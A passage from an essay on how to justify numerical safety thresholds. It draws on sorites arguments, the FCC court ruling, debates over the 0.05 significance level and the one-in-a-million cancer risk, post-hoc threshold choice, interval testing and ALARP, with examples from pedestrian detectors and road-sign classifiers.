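The model fails if it has to stay within every limit. It also fails if the developer averages the last column, which gives 1.17. It passes if exceeding the compute limit only triggers the other two tests and the verdict depends only on those tests. A developer who could choose the rule after seeing the results could get either verdict.

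Koessler and colleagues' work supports the last rule, since they regard compute as a filter and a poor measure of risk. Averaging is hard to defend, because a low score on hacking exercises doesn't make a high risk estimate acceptable. The two remaining results also aren't independent evidence if the developer used the exercises to estimate the risk. If the exercises understate what attackers can do with the model, both results are too low. The developer therefore needs to analyze the worst case as well. If the added risk could plausibly be 0.003, the model passes only on the central estimate, and the developer has to explain in the safety case why that is enough.

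## Why this threshold and not one close to it?

A limit of 0.001 on the risk that a model adds each year invites the question of why it isn't 0.0011, just as a customer might ask the maker of the road-sign classifier why 2 isn't 2.5. A critic can turn this question into an argument against defending any threshold at all. For a pedestrian detector, it goes like this:

1. A miss rate of 10% is acceptable.
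2. If a miss rate is acceptable, one that is 0.01 percentage points higher is acceptable too, because such a small difference doesn't matter.
3. Therefore, after 9,000 repetitions, a miss rate of 100% is acceptable.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for heap, because similar reasoning suggests that a heap of sand is still a heap when only one grain is left.

### Small steps that add up

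The second premise sounds true because nobody would notice the difference. Suppose a fleet of cars meets 10,000 emergencies a year in which a missed pedestrian means a collision. At a miss rate of 10%, it has about 1,000 collisions a year, and chance alone typically moves that total up or down by about 30. Raising the miss rate by 0.01 percentage points adds one collision a year, too few to show up in accident statistics or in any affordable test of the detector. But the cars still hit that extra person, and 9,000 such steps would add 9,000 people a year.

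The premise therefore equates an undetectable difference with no difference. Using smaller steps doesn't fix this. A step of 0.0001 points adds one collision per century on average, so it harms nobody in most years, but a limit on the probability of harm is meant to account for such chances.

The same reasoning works in reverse. If a miss rate of 50% is unacceptable and an improvement of 0.01 points never matters, then a detector that misses nobody is unacceptable too. The premise that such small changes never matter leads to both conclusions, so it can't be right. But rejecting it doesn't tell the developer where to set the limit, and the customer still wants to know why it is 10%.

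### Where harm changes sharply

Sometimes harm begins or jumps at a particular value, which is a reason to set the threshold there. Suppose a car is travelling towards a pedestrian at 50 kilometres per hour. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 12.1 metres to stop. If it starts braking s metres too late, it hits the pedestrian at √(2 × 8 × s) metres per second. That is about 5 kilometres per hour if it brakes 10 centimetres too late, and about 14 if it brakes a metre too late. Impact speed rises fastest over the first few centimetres, so a developer who requires the car to start braking at least 12.1 metres away can easily explain why the figure isn't 11.

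The explanation holds for one speed and one road surface. On a wet road where the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 19.3 metres to stop. Across a fleet that drives on many surfaces, the sharp points merge into a gradual curve. The developer can keep a sharp point by setting the distance for the worst surface on which the car may drive, but then has to justify that choice of surface.

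A calculated limit such as Pai's 0.124 is sharp for a different reason. It marks where the risk crosses a threshold set by regulators, and nothing changes suddenly for aircraft at that value.

### Where costs change gradually

When no sharp point exists, the developer has to weigh the harm from misses against the cost of building the detector. Let T be the permitted miss rate, in units where the best value is 1. Suppose the harm is proportional to T and the building cost is proportional to 1/T, so that their total is T + 1/T.

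| T | Total cost | Above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 25% |

The excess over the minimum is (T − 1)²/T, which is tiny near 1 and grows quickly further away. Moving T from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.009 to the total, while moving it from 1.9 to 2 adds 0.074, about eight times as much. The critic's second premise is therefore nearly true close to the best value and becomes less accurate further away. Any T between about 0.73 and 1.37 keeps the total within 5% of the minimum, so the developer needs to justify choosing from that range but can admit that the choice within it matters little.

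Thresholds in this region also work fairly well when the developer has misjudged the losses involved. If each miss does twice as much harm as the developer believed, the best T is 0.71, and choosing 1 makes the total loss about 6% higher than the minimum. If each miss does four times as much harm, the total loss is 25% higher than the minimum.

Between T = 1 and T = 1.1 the total barely changes, but the harm to pedestrians rises by 10% and the developer's cost falls by 9%. A developer who always picks the lax end of the range where the total is nearly flat lowers its own cost by increasing the harm to pedestrians, who have good reason to object even if the total stays the same.

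A threshold can also be set where gains and losses balance. Mouton and colleagues found that robust training made medical image classifiers worse on ordinary images and better on degraded ones. On one set of retinal scans, accuracy fell from 82.90% to 72.60% on ordinary images but rose from 27.72% to 60.90% on degraded ones. If a hospital counts all errors equally, robust training is the better choice once degraded scans exceed 24% of the total. For the tissue images described earlier, the figure is 37%. A hospital doesn't need a precise estimate to reject robust training if it expects 5% to 10% of scans to be degraded, or to choose it if it expects half.

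### What a fixed line is worth

Suppose the limit on a detector's miss rate is 10%, and an assessor accepts 10.01% because the excess is trivial. The next developer can make the same argument for 10.02%. One exception adds one collision a year, but if assessors keep granting small exceptions, they have no obvious place to stop. Exceeding an announced limit therefore differs from an equally small change on either side of it, because accepting the excess also gives up the limit. Developers can plan around a fixed limit and customers can compare products against it, but not if the limit is renegotiated for each case.

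US courts have accepted this kind of reason from government agencies. In *MCI WrldCom Inc v. FCC* (2001), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) thresholds for relaxing price controls on local telephone companies. For one type of service, a company got the first stage of relief once competitors had installed equipment in 15% of its local network hubs in a metropolitan area, and the second stage at 50%. Long-distance companies objected that the FCC had picked these numbers arbitrarily.

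The court upheld the FCC's thresholds. It held that an agency may not "pluck a number out of thin air", but doesn't have to find the best threshold "with pinpoint precision". The number must lie within a "zone of reasonableness", a phrase the court took from a 1978 decision. The FCC had checked local markets and found, for example, that competitors with equipment in about 18% of hubs had over 2,000 miles of their own fibre. That evidence supports a threshold of around 15% without ruling out 14% or 20%. The court also accepted as legitimate the FCC's desire for a test that was easy to verify and did not require a slow market analysis for every request.

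Under the same decision, calling a number a "policy determination" doesn't exempt it from review, and the agency must explain how the number relates to the problem it is meant to solve. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* describes an earlier case, from 1980, in which the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, because the responsible agency had not first determined that the actual concentrations posed a significant risk. The agency had instead tried to reduce carcinogens as far as technology allowed. If a car maker offered a perturbation budget of 8/255 as a safety limit, it would have trouble meeting either requirement, since nobody has related that number to collisions.

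A private developer should also expect less trust than the FCC received. The D.C. Circuit presumed the agency's action was valid, partly because Congress had given the FCC the job and the agency had considered public comments. A company that sets a limit for its own product has no such mandate and profits from making the limit lax.

The predictability of a fixed limit doesn't justify choosing 10% either, because a limit of 9% or 11% would have been just as predictable if the assessor had announced it first. A rigid limit may also keep a detector with a miss rate of 10.01% off the road, even where that detector would replace something worse.

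### The 0.05 significance level

Scientists have argued for decades about the threshold for calling a result "statistically significant". By custom, a result qualifies if one at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. In 2018 Daniel Benjamin and colleagues proposed lowering this level to 0.5% for claims of new discoveries. Daniël Lakens and colleagues replied that year that researchers should choose and justify a level for each study. According to *Scientific Hypothesis-Testing Strengthens Neuroscience Research*, Benjamin's group wanted fewer false positives, while Lakens's group warned that a stricter level would make researchers miss more real effects, and wanted to drop the term "statistical significance" altogether.

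The case for 0.005 depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. Suppose researchers test ten false hypotheses for every true one, and their studies detect 80% of real effects. At a level of 0.05, false positives make up 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8), or 38%, of significant results. At 0.005 they make up 6%. But in a field that tests one false hypothesis for every true one, a level of 0.05 is enough to give 6%. The same target for false positives therefore leads to levels ten times apart in the two fields, which supports Lakens and colleagues' objection to a single level.

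The blog post *Let's Set Half a Percent as the Standard for Statistical Significance* quotes replication rates and a sample-size estimate from the original proposal. When other researchers repeated published psychology studies, 50% of those with a p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics, the figures were 85% and 44%. Under the 0.005 threshold, studies would need samples about 70% larger to keep the same chance of detecting an effect. The replication rates are a good reason to distrust results just below 0.05, but they compare two broad groups of studies, and a threshold of 0.004 or 0.008 would probably have produced a similar contrast.

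*Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* (Mudge, Baker and colleagues, 2012) shows how to calculate the significance level. The researcher first names the smallest effect worth detecting, then picks the level that minimizes the average of the false-positive rate and the rate of missing that effect. The researcher can also weight the two errors by how serious each one is. In the following example, the weights are equal, the test is one-sided, and the smallest effect worth detecting is three standard errors in the small study and six in a study with four times as much data.

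| Significance level | Average error, small study | Average error, large study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.005 | 17% | 0.27% |
| Best level | 6.7% (at 0.067) | 0.13% (at 0.0013) |

In the small study, 0.05 is almost as good as the best level, and 0.005 is much worse. In the large study, 0.05 gives an average error about 18 times as high as the best level does. A customary threshold can therefore be nearly optimal for one use and far from optimal for another.

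Neither proposal seems to have changed habits quickly. A fixed threshold is hard to negotiate away, which also makes it hard to correct. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* found that significance levels other than 0.05 remained extremely rare, with no notable change over time. In 57% of the articles with p-values, the study's software found no stated level.

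### One in a million

Environmental regulators use a similar threshold, a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million from exposure to a substance. For *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991), Kelly and her colleagues telephoned federal and state agencies, former officials and environmental groups to find out where the number came from. One respondent had assumed that people chose it because one in a million "sounded like such a nice phrase", but nobody could name a source.

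Kelly traced it to a 1961 paper by Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute. They needed a definition of "safe" to work out how many laboratory animals a test requires, and assumed a risk of one in 100 million. Mantel told her that they "just pulled it out of a hat". The paper states the figure as the level of "virtual safety" for its calculations, without deriving it (*Excerpt — Mantel & Bryan (1961)*).

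In 1973 the FDA proposed a risk limit of one in 100 million for residues of cancer-causing animal drugs in meat, and in 1977 it relaxed the limit to one in a million. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a set of notes that quotes the official notices, reports that the FDA considered the stricter figure "unduly limiting" without much benefit to health. The agency wanted the highest limit that would not significantly increase human cancer, so that farmers could use the drugs. Outside suggestions ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100 million. The FDA admitted that it was "difficult to choose" between one in a million and one in 10,000, and chose one in a million as the more cautious figure.

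The number chosen in 1977 was not completely arbitrary, though Kelly calls it that. The FDA's two conditions define a range of acceptable limits and explain why one in 100 million was a poor choice, but not why the limit should be one in a million rather than one in 300,000. The record is also unclear about how much debate there was. Kelly reports that the FDA received only two comments, while the agency's 1979 notice refers to many, so the two sources may be describing different rounds of comment.

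Kelly's stronger criticism is that officials outside the FDA later used one in a million as the most risk that a hazardous waste site may add. The FDA had meant the figure as "essentially zero", a level below which it would not look further, and stated that this was not a definition of acceptable risk. Kelly compares this change to treating a car that moves at less than one mile per hour as stationary, and then making one mile per hour the speed limit on the motorway.

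The confusion has continued since her paper. *Occupational Exposure to Formaldehyde and Cancer Risk Assessment in an Anatomy Laboratory* says the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prescribes one in a million as the acceptable level, but its next sentence says the agency aims for a range between one in 10,000 and one in a million. The same paper gives a value of one in 1,000 for NIOSH, the US workplace safety institute, and *Occurrence of Phthalate Esters in Coffee and Risk Assessment* gives one in 100,000 for Health Canada.

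These differences matter. If 300 million people had lifelong exposure, a risk of one in a million would mean at most 300 extra cancers over a lifetime, or about 4 a year. A risk of one in 10,000 would mean up to 400 a year. A hundred substances that each add a risk of one in a million together add about one in 10,000, so a regulator who considers each one negligible repeats the error in the argument from small steps.

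In the disputes over significance levels and acceptable cancer risk, the opposing sides propose thresholds that differ by at least a factor of ten. Hardly anyone argues for a significance level of 0.048 or a cancer risk of 1.1 in a million. Asking why a threshold was chosen over one close to it is mostly a debating tactic, unless a particular system's result falls between the two.

### Thresholds chosen after the results

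A developer who already knows a model's result can easily choose a threshold that the model passes. A road-sign classifier that withstands changes up to size 2.3 passes if the developer then sets the threshold at 2.2, and a worse one that withstands changes up to 1.5 passes if the threshold is set at 1.4. A test like this provides no evidence, because every model would pass it.

In the earlier comparison of decision rules, under the strict rule with a limit of 10% fixed in advance, a detector with a true miss rate of 8% was more than 700 times as likely to pass as one with 12%. If the developer instead chooses the limit afterwards so that the detector passes, both detectors pass every time, and a pass no longer helps to tell them apart.

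Scientific journals often have a rule against this. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* quotes a common version, which requires authors to define the significance threshold in the methods section and not vary it in the results. The paper rejects the rule because it preserves a crude division between significant and non-significant results, and because p < 0.05 is very weak evidence. The objection is fair in science, where a reader can remain undecided. A car maker needs a limit because it has to decide whether to install the detector, but it should publish the measured value and its uncertainty along with the verdict.

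A developer can still have a legitimate reason to change the threshold later, such as finding an arithmetic error, learning that misses cause more collisions than expected, or moving the system to a different use. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view of the FCC, holding that an agency may change its mind if it explains why. The developer's reason has to be independent of the test result, and a reviewer can check this by asking whether the developer would have made the same change if the system had already passed. The same question applies when AI developers revise their frameworks, and dated versions at least let outsiders compare the old wording with the new.

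For a pedestrian detector, a useful record of a change might look like this:

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Old and new limit | 10%, raised to 12% |
| Reason | New brakes shorten the stopping distance |
| Evidence | Track tests by the brake supplier, with dates |
| Results known at the time | Version 4 had an upper confidence bound of 10.8% |
| Verdicts | Fails the old limit, passes the new one |
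| Approval | A safety manager who doesn't answer to the project team |
| Further test | A new version on images the team has not seen |

The timing is suspicious because the change turns a fail into a pass. But better brakes do leave more time for detection, whatever version 4 scored. The reviewer should recalculate the limit from the track tests and ask whether the team also looked for changes that would have tightened it. If heavier batteries had lengthened the stopping distance in the same year, for example, an honest team would account for both changes.

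### Testing the ends of an interval

A developer can often avoid defending a single threshold by writing down, before the test, the laxest and strictest thresholds that someone could reasonably defend, with a reason for each. A system that meets the strictest threshold passes, and one that misses the laxest fails, whichever value in the range is right. The developer has to argue for a particular value only if the result falls between the two.

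Suppose trials show that ordinary road grime changes sign pictures by up to 1.6 units, and that people begin to misread the signs at 2.1. If the threshold were below 1.6, a classifier that dirt can fool could pass. If it were above 2.1, a classifier would have to do better than people to pass. The developer can show that the classifier withstands changes of 2.2 units, after allowing for measurement error, so it passes at any threshold between 1.6 and 2.1. Choosing 1.9 over another value in that range therefore wouldn't change the result. A threshold of 2.5 would be too strict because drivers themselves misread signs at that level.

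If people don't misread signs until 3.0, the interval runs from 1.6 to 3.0, and whether the classifier passes depends on which value is chosen as the threshold. The developer can improve the classifier, run more trials to narrow the interval, or restrict the car to conditions where changes are usually smaller. More test pictures would help only if the classifier's measured score is uncertain, because a classifier that truly withstands 2.2 will stay in the middle of the interval. If none of this works, the developer has to argue for one value. The strictest value is the natural default, since the people at risk should not bear the risk created by the developer's uncertainty.

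The choice of measurement method can matter more than the choice of threshold. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the FDA assessed the cancer risk from contaminated seafood. Rotkin-Ellman and Solomon (2012), in *FDA Risk Assessment of Seafood Contamination after the BP Oil Spill*, report that parameters and methods chosen to protect vulnerable people gave results that differed from the FDA's by up to four orders of magnitude. Changing the risk limit from one in 100,000 to one in a million is only a tenfold difference. The developer of the road-sign classifier should at least repeat the comparison with a stronger attack and another defensible set of pictures.

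The ends of the interval also need to be justified, including why it stops at 1.6 and not 1.5. A developer who sets them after the test can place them to suit the result, just as with a single threshold. But a small mistake at one end does less damage, because it usually turns a clear verdict into one that the developer has to argue for, whereas the same mistake in a single threshold turns a fail into a pass.

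### Bands and ALARP

Regulators can build such an interval into the rule itself. Kelly quotes New Jersey's policy for waste incinerators, which treats an added cancer risk below one in a million as negligible and one above one in 10,000 as unacceptable. Officials judge anything in between case by case, so an incinerator at 1.1 in a million is not automatically banned. The EPA's rules for hazardous waste sites similarly use one in a million as a "point of departure" and treat risks up to one in 10,000 as generally acceptable. Decisions become harder to predict under such rules, because officials have discretion over a hundredfold range of risk.

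The duty to make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) gives developers a rule for risks that are neither unacceptable nor negligible. *A Framework to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) combines this duty with a fixed limit. It divides the claim that a learned component is sufficiently safe into two parts, that the component meets a quantitative safety target and that its risk is ALARP. A test on unseen data can support the first part. For the second, the developer has to show which improvements it considered and why it stopped where it did.

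Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 11% of pedestrians, and the developer could add three measures, one at a time. The regulator values a prevented injury at $1 million and considers spending more than three times that amount to prevent one grossly disproportionate.

| Measure | Miss rate afterwards | Cost per injury prevented |
|---|---|---|
| More night images | 9% | $0.2 million |
| Second camera | 6% | $1.5 million |
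| Third camera | 5.5% | $20 million |

With only a fixed limit, the developer could stop at 11% if the limit were 12%, at 9% if it were 10%, and at 6% if it were 8%. With the ALARP duty, the developer has to add the night images and the second camera in all three cases and ends at 6%. Any limit of 6% or higher therefore leads to the same result.

One objection to ALARP is that it lets developers bargain, because they usually supply the cost estimates. A developer that puts the second camera at $3.5 million per injury prevented may stop at 9%. The factor of three is also a threshold, and someone could ask why it isn't two or four. Either would give the same result as three in this example, but a factor of one would let the developer leave out the second camera.

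The objection is strong against ALARP alone but weaker against ALARP combined with a fixed limit, because the limit doesn't depend on cost estimates. If the limit is 8%, a developer who claims the second camera would cost $3.5 million still has to install it or keep the detector off the road. If the limit is 10%, whether the cars miss 6% or 9% of pedestrians depends on the cost estimate, so the regulator should get that estimate from someone who doesn't sell the car.
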